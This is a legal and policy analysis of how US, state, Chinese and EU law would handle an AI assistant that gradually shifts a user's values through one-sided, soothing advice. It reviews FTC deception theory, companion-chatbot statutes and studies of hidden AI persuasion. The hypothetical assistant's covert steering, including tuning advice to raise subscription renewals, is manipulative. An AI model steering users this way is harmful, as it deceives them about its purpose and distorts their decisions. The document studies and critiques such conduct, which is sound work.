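The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. If the user and the company in the test case were American, a regulator would probably begin with section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces section 5. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a practice that meets either test is unlawful. Several US states and China have drawn up rules specifically for companion chatbots.

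### Deception about the advice and its purpose

In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set out three elements:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the practice targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
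3. It is material, meaning that it would probably influence what the consumer does or decides about "a product or service".

The FTC considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently, and it does not look for any further harm. It calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". The user's contentment would therefore do little to help the company, although it is the company's best defence under the AI Act.

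The invented research in FALSE CLAIM is plainly a misrepresentation, and a reasonable person could believe it. Materiality is less certain. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, because businesses tend to advertise what they think consumers care about. That reasoning does not apply to a reply that nobody at the company chose to write, so the FTC might need evidence that the claim mattered to the user, such as her repeated questions about the degree.

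The FTC would also have to connect the invented research to a product or service. Its 1983 statement refers to "a product or service", whereas the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive refers to "the product", so the FTC could argue that the research affected her conduct regarding a university course. That argument would be weak, because nearly all the examples in the statement concern the seller's own goods. A safer argument would be that the company misled her about how far she could rely on its assistant.

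In the base version, the FTC would have to rely on the company's failure to disclose that the replies leaned one way. The FTC does not treat every omission as deceptive, even when the missing information would have benefited consumers. The omission must make something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation. If the company had advertised a balanced adviser, the FTC could compare that promise with the replies. Without a promise, it might need a survey showing that users expect balance.

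The company could also argue that the assistant gave only opinions. The FTC generally does not challenge opinions if consumers understand their source and limitations, and "a life can be complete without a certificate" is clearly an opinion. But the FTC can act against an opinion that misrepresents its basis. The user probably took the replies as a judgement about her situation, but they were shaped in large part by what other people had liked after a few seconds of reading. This argument for FTC action is promising, although the company never described the basis of the advice.

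The FTC could take the length of the conversations into account because it considers a whole course of dealing. In the 1983 statement, it says it will examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately" when judging advertising. A company could not defend eight months of one-sided advice just by showing that each reply was harmless.

COMMERCIAL is a stronger case. The FTC has found information about a product's purpose to be material, and it presumes that omitted information is material when the seller knew an ordinary consumer would need it. The company knew it had tuned the assistant to raise renewals. A user who asks for advice about her thesis can reasonably expect the assistant to be trying to help her with it.

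Under the 1983 statement, the FTC examines a case closely before suing over products that are cheap, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. This might make the FTC hesitate over a monthly subscription, which is fairly cheap and which the user renews often. But she cannot easily evaluate a leaning she has not noticed, and in COMMERCIAL the company tuned the replies because it wanted repeat customers.

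### The FTC's proposal on undisclosed objectives

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July 2026, applies the deception test to companies that market AI systems. It bears directly on hidden aims in AI advice. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes its central claim, that companies are likely to deceive consumers if they steer outputs "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users" without adequate disclosure.

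The proposal stems from President Trump's order that the FTC address state laws requiring changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC (2026) presents the problem mainly as the pursuit of undisclosed ideological aims, and singles out Colorado's AI law, which it thinks pushes companies towards such aims. But the theory also extends to undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), and Reed Smith lists profit among the possible motives.

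Steering an assistant towards renewals, as in COMMERCIAL, fits this theory well. OPEN probably satisfies the proposal because the assistant repeatedly discloses its leaning in the conversation. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. The proposal is less useful for FALSE CLAIM because the FTC generally excuses hallucinations as a technological limitation.

The base version of the test case is harder to bring under the FTC's proposal. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, describes the test as whether a company deliberately built its system to give worse answers to serve some other aim. Nobody at the company in the test case intended a worse reply. ZwillGen also points out that models drift towards telling users what they want to hear, because users prefer validation. A developer who corrects that drift is also steering the model. In ZwillGen's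 view, the proposal doesn't show how to tell whether such a correction overrides the user's objectives or makes the answers more accurate.

More fundamentally, ZwillGen objects that there is often no best answer from which a company could depart. The firm asked three leading chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century and got three different but defensible lists. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), a submission by a former FTC official, applies the same point to personal advice. The FTC's own account of how people use AI includes relationships, personal development and spirituality. Sayyed argues that well-designed systems can give many defensible answers in these areas, and that the FTC cannot establish the "best output" as a fact.

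This objection is strong against any claim that the user should have received different advice. It is weaker in COMMERCIAL, where the FTC could use the company's records of what it tuned the assistant for to argue that the user was given a false impression of the assistant's purpose, without deciding whether she ought to finish her degree. Sayyed would still keep a narrower version of the theory, limited to claims that someone can check, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint.

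Sayyed also doubts the evidence about what users expect. The FTC relied on a report that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 per cent of the time. That may show that people rely on the answers, but they could do so while expecting the system to balance accuracy against safety, tone and other aims. The FTC itself accepts that systems often pursue several objectives. Few users, however, would expect advice about a thesis to depend on what keeps them subscribed, and a survey could test this.

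The proposal is not binding law. Both FTC commissioners voted to publish it, and the comment period closed on 31 July. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the agency had not said whether or when it would issue a final version.

### Unfairness and influence that nobody notices

Unfairness does not require a misleading claim or omission, so it might seem better suited to true but one-sided advice. But Congress has limited it by statute. Under section 5(n) of the Act, quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), the FTC has no authority to declare a practice unfair unless the practice:

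- causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- causes an injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid themselves;
- has no benefits to consumers or competition that outweigh the injury.

#### Substantial injury

The FTC explained these conditions in a 1980 letter to two senators. Substantial injury usually means losing money or facing an unwarranted risk to health or safety. "Emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" do not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC allows an exception in extreme cases where someone can clearly demonstrate a tangible injury, and compares such cases to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors.

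The change in the user's idea of living well and her fading wish to see her friends are about as subjective as injuries can be, if they are injuries at all. The lost degree is different because the FTC could estimate any earnings she gave up, as a court could under the AI Act.

US law is more favourable to a regulator than the AI Act on one point. The FTC accepts that an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", whereas the European Commission requires a significant effect on individuals. With the renewal rates in the earlier illustration of COMMERCIAL, soothing replies bring in about one extra payment per subscriber over eight renewals. At $20 a month, that is about $20 million more for a company that began with a million subscribers.

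#### Whether the user could have avoided it

The FTC normally relies on consumers to compare alternatives and reject bad ones. The company would point out that the user could have cancelled at any time, asked for arguments for finishing, or talked to her sister. None of this would have been difficult or expensive.

But she did not notice the leaning, so she had no reason to take these precautions, although she had the means. In *Orkin* (1988), a case about a pest control company that raised fees it had promised to keep fixed, a federal appeals court explained that consumers can avoid an injury beforehand if they have reason to expect it and the means to prevent it. The court also considered whether consumers could limit the damage afterwards. The user could perhaps re-enrol, but the assistant's influence may have removed her wish to.

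An influence that someone has not noticed may still be reasonably avoidable, because people often miss things that ordinary attention would reveal. The user had all the replies in front of her, so a court would have to ask whether a reasonable user would have spotted the pattern over eight months. In the base version, the answer is uncertain. In COMMERCIAL, she could not have discovered the company's tuning however carefully she read the replies, although she might have noticed their tone. In OPEN, she knew about the leaning and heard the other side, so she could reasonably have avoided its effects.

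The FTC's explanation of its purpose partly supports each side. It wrote in 1980 that it brings cases to stop sellers from behaving in a way that "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free decisions, not to second-guess the wisdom of consumers' decisions. An undisclosed leaning might be such an obstacle, but withdrawing from a university is the kind of decision whose wisdom the FTC prefers not to judge.

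#### Benefits and public policy

The FTC weighs the injury against any benefits and considers what a remedy would cost. The user gained some peace of mind, and subscribers in COMMERCIAL received the extra months of service they paid for. The company's defence is weaker because it could preserve most of these benefits while disclosing the leaning and giving both sides, as in OPEN.

The FTC can also use established public policy as evidence of injury, though Beales, a former director of its consumer protection bureau, says such policy has only a subsidiary role in the modern test. Laws that subsidise university study suggest that legislators value a degree, but no well-established policy ranks finishing one above a calmer life.

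If the user has depression, the FTC might argue that the company exercised undue influence over a highly susceptible group. In 1980, the FTC gave the example of promoting fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. But because undue influence is hard to define, the FTC reserved this power for "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury, and soothing replies are not coercive in any ordinary sense.

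The FTC would probably lose an unfairness case over the base version, most likely because it could not prove a substantial net injury. It would have a better unfairness argument in COMMERCIAL, but deception about the assistant's purpose would be easier to prove.

### The companion-chatbot inquiry and later cases

The FTC has shown some interest in how chatbots affect users over time. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report on their companion products. According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* (2025), they had 45 days to reply. The FTC asked how they evaluated the safety of chatbots acting as companions, limited harm to children and teenagers, and informed users and parents of the risks.

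The FTC used its power under section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. Such studies can take years, and the FTC does not appear to have published a report on this one. The companies' answers could be useful evidence about COMMERCIAL, since the orders also asked how companies make money from users' engagement. But the inquiry concentrated on minors, and its stated concerns did not include changes in a healthy adult's values.

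A second investigation is broader but less clearly about influence. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). It then subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Neither report connects this investigation to the companion inquiry.

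The FTC has also been instructed to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation" and to review its existing orders, according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool, that had treated supplying the means to produce fake reviews as unfair. The FTC is therefore unlikely to use unfairness against sincere advice.

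States can act on their own, because each has a consumer protection law, often modelled on section 5. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reported that eight states had sued OpenAI under such laws. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* describes a suit over what the company told people about ChatGPT's safety. Florida has also sued. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use Florida's complaint as a model, and expects it to draw legislators' attention to conduct they might ban.

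Courts have not yet ruled on these accusations. A claim that a company misled people about safety is easier to bring than a claim about users' values, because a court can compare what the company said with what it knew. To bring a similar case about an assistant's slant, a state would need to show that the company said the assistant's advice was balanced, or that users had good reason to expect it to be.

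### State laws on companion chatbots

Some state legislatures have written rules for chatbot conversations. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August 2026 and warned of a patchwork that would be hard to comply with. Ambrose favours transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. The first laws to pass, in California and New York, mostly contain safeguards of that last kind, for users in crisis and users who may forget that they are talking to software.

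#### California

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law excludes systems used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The assistant in the test case remembers the user and talks with her about her friendships, so it may well count as a companion chatbot even though the company sells it as a general-purpose product.

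Coverage would change little for the adult user. A covered operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human, and maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. But the user in the base version is not in crisis and knows she is talking to an AI.

If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. In the test case, the assistant's influence comes from many short sessions, so a 15-year-old who talks to it for 20 minutes on two or three evenings a week would never see that reminder.

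An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The requirement was closer to COMMERCIAL than anything in the final law, although a steady supply of soothing replies is not an unpredictable reward.

People who suffer an actual injury from a violation can sue for damages, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator. But they must show that the operator violated one of these duties, and the law does not require balanced advice.

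A related California bill, AB 1064, addressed the cause of the problem more directly. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably, among other things, put validating a child's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety. The assistant's leaning is similar, since it learned it from people who preferred soothing replies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors' use of these products.

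Even AB 1064 would not clearly have covered the VULNERABLE variant. The assistant's replies to the 15-year-old are accurate, and losing interest in a qualification is not a safety issue in the usual sense. The bill also addressed a chatbot that validates what a child already wants, whereas in the first month this user wants to finish the qualification and the assistant gently works against that wish.

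#### New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. An operator must have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. It must also tell users, at the start of an interaction and every three hours while the interaction continues, that they are not communicating with a human. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek civil penalties.

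The definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's. The system must simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of three things:

- remembering past interactions and preferences in order to personalise the conversation;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The assistant in the test case does the first and the third. The example doesn't show it asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so it might fall outside the law. This is an odd place to draw the line for conversation that changes a user's values, because an assistant that never asked how she felt could affect her just as much by answering every practical question with the same view of a good life.

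#### Texas

Texas came closest to banning manipulative techniques, but it adopted a narrower law. The first version of its AI bill, HB 1709, copied much of Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, including the ban on subliminal and purposefully manipulative techniques. The law Texas adopted, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. Its section on manipulating human behaviour forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes.

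No version of the test case would breach this ban. Giving up a degree is neither self-harm nor a crime, and in the base version nobody intended the user to do it. An advantage of the narrower wording is that a court can recognise suicide or a crime without a theory of well-being. But because the wording covers only a short list of results, the ban would allow a company to use deeply manipulative methods to bring about any other result.

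#### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's House Bill 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed in March 2026 and which takes effect in 2027, lists "manipulative engagement techniques" that companion chatbots may not use with minors. These include excessive praise meant to create attachment, pretending to be lonely or distressed when a user wants to leave, and output designed to isolate the user from family or friends. The second technique matches the pleading that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps when users said goodbye.

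The item about isolation is the most relevant to the 15-year-old in the VULNERABLE variant, because the assistant encourages her to accept distance from her friends. But its replies are not designed to isolate her or make her depend on it. In COMMERCIAL, evidence that the company wanted her to spend more time in the app would help a regulator, but the regulator would still have to show that the company designed the replies about friendship to keep her there.

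### China's draft on human-like interaction

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. The final rules may differ, but the draft addresses the psychological effects of conversation much more fully than the American laws do. It covers services offered to the public in mainland China that simulate human personality, thinking and communication styles, and that interact with people emotionally. It might cover a general-purpose assistant that comforts its users, but it would not cover one that only answers questions.

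The draft combines duties found in several American laws. Providers would have to make clear that users are talking to an AI, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide. Providers could not obstruct users who want to leave. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

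Three other provisions go beyond this and apply to adults:

- Providers may not use algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce users to make unreasonable decisions.
- They may not offer services that damage users' relationships with other people.
- They may not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

The ban on inducing unreasonable decisions resembles the EU's manipulation ban but has no threshold of significant harm. However, an authority would have to decide whether withdrawing from the university was unreasonable, which is a more direct judgement about the user's choice than EU law requires. Officials could disagree about whether abandoning a degree after six years is sensible or a waste.

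The provision on relationships better fits the part of the test case that other laws miss. If damage to relationships is enough, an authority would not need to find a distorted decision, which the AI Act requires. The company could argue that the friendships were already distant and that the assistant only helped her accept this. That argument has some merit, but over eight months she also stopped wanting to repair them.

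The rule on design goals would probably not cover the base version, because the company had no such goal. COMMERCIAL comes closer to being covered, but aiming to raise renewals and time spent is not quite the same as aiming at dependence.

Unlike the Western laws, the draft also takes a position on values. It would require providers to use training data that reflects "core socialist values" and traditional Chinese culture. This would make enforcement easier by giving authorities an official standard for judging an assistant's leaning, but it protects the state's preferred values at least as much as the user's own. An assistant could comply while moving a user away from her own values and towards those the state approves of.

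### Which wording comes closest

The table compares what the four American laws and China's draft treat as wrong.

| | Hidden identity | Self-harm | Dependence | Emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Notice if users could be misled | Prevention and referral protocol | Break reminders for minors | No rule |
| New York | Notice at the start and every three hours | Detection and referral protocol | No rule | No rule |
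| Texas | No rule in the manipulation ban | Ban on intentional encouragement | No rule | No rule |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Notice | Protocol | Limits for minors | Listed techniques, for minors |
| China, 2025 draft | Notice and reminders | Human takeover | Forbidden as a design goal | Forbidden |

Rules against chatbots hiding that they are AI do the least about value change, since the user knew from the first evening that she was talking to an AI. Self-harm rules apply to a few serious cases. Rules on dependence come closer to addressing value change, because a user who relies on one adviser is more exposed to its leanings. But she can change her values without becoming dependent, as the 15-year-old could under the EU's KIDS Act proposal.

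Of these texts, China's draft comes closest to covering conversation that changes a user's values, mainly because of its provision on damaged relationships and its ban on setting out to control users' psychology. Neither provision refers to values. Both would cover some of this conversation because of its effects or purpose, but would miss an assistant that changed what a user cared about while leaving her friendships intact. Among the American texts, the vetoed AB 1064 comes closest to the mechanism in the base version because it addressed excessive validation, but it protected only children.

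For an adult in the United States, general deception law is more useful than any of the chatbot laws. It could require a company to disclose that it tuned its chatbot's advice to increase subscription renewals, and perhaps that the advice favored one view, though the First Amendment may limit what regulators can require. UK law is closer to EU law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive in April 2025 and kept its focus on transactional decisions, so a British authority would have much the same difficulty connecting a change of values to a decision about a product.

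## Proving gradual influence and enforcing the AI Act's ban

Even if a court settled every question about the wording of Article 5, an authority would still have to show that the assistant's replies leaned one way, that this was likely to change users' decisions, and that significant harm was likely to follow. The European Commission's guidelines require only a plausible causal link, but a company facing a large fine would contest the evidence for it. Much of the recent research concerns opinions on public policy, and most of the experiments lasted no more than a few weeks.

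### How far open and hidden persuasion move opinions

AI systems that openly try to change people's minds often succeed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the second experiment, the debaters received coaching, and an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as they did only tied with them. This suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying more information. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers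 at raising donations for Save the Children, so it can affect what people do as well as what they say.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden influence in ordinary use, which is closer to the test case. The researchers built a general-purpose assistant, had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and participants in one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

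The hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

One reason for the small effect in this experiment does not apply to the test case, though a company could still cite the result to argue that hidden influence hardly works. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the topic. The user in the test case brings up her degree, so the assistant has a chance to influence her on most evenings. When Velez and colleagues paid people in a side experiment to discuss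 social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it, attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Another finding helps the company more. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings averaged 1.87 conversations with hidden arguments, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their views moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no clear build-up. This is some evidence against the earlier illustration's assumption that 85 small nudges add up. However, with so few persuasive conversations per person, the experiment can't show what 85 would do.

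The hidden instruction also had a commercial drawback, since users of that assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. A leaning learned from users' own ratings may not have this drawback. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

### From opinions to values

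These results do not show how far an assistant can change a person's values. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it. Values, however, usually take years to change. On the other hand, someone who asks for advice about her own life may be more open to influence than someone who hears a passing remark about economic policy.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. They asked 200 US adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas and complete a standard questionnaire on value priorities after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, most participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Those who talked with a model gave more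 weight to personal interests relative to social ones, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone considered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

This supports one premise of the base version, that an assistant can shift people's value priorities without anyone intending it. But the models mainly strengthened self-enhancement, a group of values that includes achievement, so the shift was in roughly the opposite direction from the one in the test case. The participants were also considering other people's problems. A temporary shift could still matter if a user made a lasting decision before it faded, or if the next conversation renewed it.

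Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a more durable effect when the chatbot argued for a particular change in judgment. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. On average, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both shifts were still present two weeks later, and participants found the chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

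The sample was small. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, though the researchers report that they ruled this out as an explanation. Even so, a judgement about someone else's nepotism is closer to an opinion than to a view of how to live.

Studies of real conversations are less artificial than experiments. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted value judgements in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations with Claude. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion. But their scale for value judgements mainly measures how far users hand over moral judgement to the AI. At the severe end, a user might say "I only trust your ethical guidance". The user in the test case asks practical questions and makes up her own mind, so her conversations, rated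 separately, would probably each count as mild at most.

### Whether people act on the advice

Article 5(1)(a) requires that a person take a decision, so an authority would also want evidence about what people do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which 2,302 UK residents talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed personal topics said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Even when the advice was consequential or hard to reverse, more than 60 per cent said they had followed it. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The personal conversations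 brought no lasting gain in well-being over those about hobbies.

An authority could use this trial to argue that people act on what an assistant tells them, including on serious matters. The trial is weaker evidence that the assistant changes their decisions, because participants reported their own behaviour and some may have followed advice to do what they already intended. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a chatbot more inclined to agree with its user did not push people's decisions further in the direction they already leaned, though the conversations lasted four minutes at most.

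In the trial closest to the user's decision about her degree, young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either with a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions in a written form. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the larger of two studies, which 224 people completed, those who talked with the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and with a weaker sense that their lives had purpose. These effects were small, at 0.05 to 0.08 on a standardised scale.

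Nepal and colleagues then analysed the transcripts to find out why. The agent's frequent praise was not linked to any outcome, but the participants it pressed most often for a decision ended up the most doubtful. This explanation would not apply to the assistant in the test case, which soothes and does not press. It is also uncertain whether the pressing caused the doubt, because the agent asked again when people hesitated, and those who were already doubtful may have hesitated more.

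Two other experiments are relevant to her friendships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those given an AI had 12 advice sessions with it over three weeks. The sycophantic AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk with ChatGPT every day for 28 days and reports a shift in whom they preferred to talk to. An authority could use both studies to argue that the assistant contributed to the decline in the user's wish for company.

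The assistant's memory may matter less than repeated contact. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Repeated contact changed how close they felt to the AI and how competent they thought it was more than personalisation did. An authority that concentrated on the assistant's memory might therefore overlook the effect of talking to the same adviser several times a week.

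Longer studies tend to have a different weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. But only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned. The researchers also did not assign anyone to use a companion, so people who were already becoming lonelier may have relied on it more.

### How many people an experiment would need

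Suppose an authority wanted to detect an average shift of 0.05 standard deviations, somewhat more than Velez and colleagues found. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d², where d is the shift in standard deviations. Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The authority would need about 6,300 people per group. Detecting half that shift would take four times as many.

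Researchers need fewer people if they know what those people thought beforehand. Velez and colleagues compared groups of roughly 1,150 and 1,400 people, and their margin of uncertainty was less than half what is normal for groups of that size. The same gain in precision would reduce the 6,300 people needed to about 1,300. But an authority that opened a case after eight months would have no measurement of users' values from the first month, unless it could reconstruct one from their early conversations.

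An average also doesn't show how the effect is distributed. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in 20 moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved. The difference matters under Article 5 because the European Commission requires significant harm to individuals. Counting major decisions, such as leaving university, would therefore be more useful than averaging people's answers on a scale.

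### Why a group effect does not prove one person's claim

Suppose such an experiment found that 12 per cent of people with the assistant dropped an important ambition within a year, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Out of 1,000 users, 120 would drop an ambition, but about 100 would have done so anyway. The assistant would account for about 20 of the 120 cases, or about one in six.

If one of those 120 people sued the company with only the group figures as evidence, the chance that the assistant had made the difference would be about 17 per cent. Where a court requires a cause to be more likely than not, those figures would be enough only if the assistant more than doubled the rate, to above 20 per cent.

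The one-in-six figure assumes that the assistant never encouraged anyone to persist. If it led 50 people to give up and kept 30 others going, the net effect would still be 20, but the assistant would be responsible for 50 of the 120 cases, or 42 per cent. The totals can't show which happened. Evidence about the individual can help. The user's request for a study plan in the first month suggests that she might have persisted without the assistant, though her six years of delay suggest that she might have given up anyway.

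An authority enforcing Article 5 has an easier task, because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely". Twenty extra lost degrees per 1,000 users might meet that standard even if nobody could identify the 20 people. But the authority would need to compare those users with users of the same assistant without the leaning, not with people who had no assistant.

### Who enforces Article 5 and with what powers

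The rules for enforcing the manipulation bans took effect on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the bans did, according to a report published by the Council of the EU. The European Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

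The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger share of enforcement. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including for law enforcement and some high-risk systems, but none that clearly covers a general-purpose assistant.

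The company in the test case would therefore answer to the AI Office if it built its own model, and to a national market surveillance authority if it adapted another company's model.

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller businesses (JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026)). The Act sets no minimum fine, so penalties may vary between member states (Euronews, 2025). National authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. An order to correct the system's leaning would probably matter more to users than a fine.

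Authorities can test a system as well as ask questions about it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), national authorities can request documents and evaluate systems. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) describes similar powers for the AI Office, including access to models. For the most powerful models, the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

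Past conversations may be harder to obtain. The Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose assistant that gives personal advice is probably not one. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reports that the amendments postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. The assistant's provider may have deleted old conversations, which data protection law often encourages, and may no longer have the version of the model that wrote them. An authority that began investigating after the user withdrew might find the note about her stress but not the replies that led to it.

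It is unclear whether any authority had opened a manipulation case under Article 5 by early December 2026. The enforcement rules had applied only since August, and an authority can begin an inquiry without announcing it. Before August, the Commission had used other EU digital laws against risks from generative AI, as in its investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act.

### What evidence could be enough

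Comparing versions of the model would be the cheapest way to prove that it leans towards soothing replies. The authority could obtain the versions from before and after the training on users' ratings, send both the same messages, and have people classify the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If the share of soothing replies rose from 50 to 88 per cent, as in the earlier illustration, 100 test conversations with each version would leave little doubt that the difference was real. The messages should include long invented histories and notes, because part of the leaning appears only after months of use.

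Researchers have already used similar methods. Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would bring up basic income. They argue that outside audits could detect hidden persuasion because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies. Nepal and colleagues used language models to classify all 17,930 turns of the career conversations, after checking the models' accuracy against human coders.

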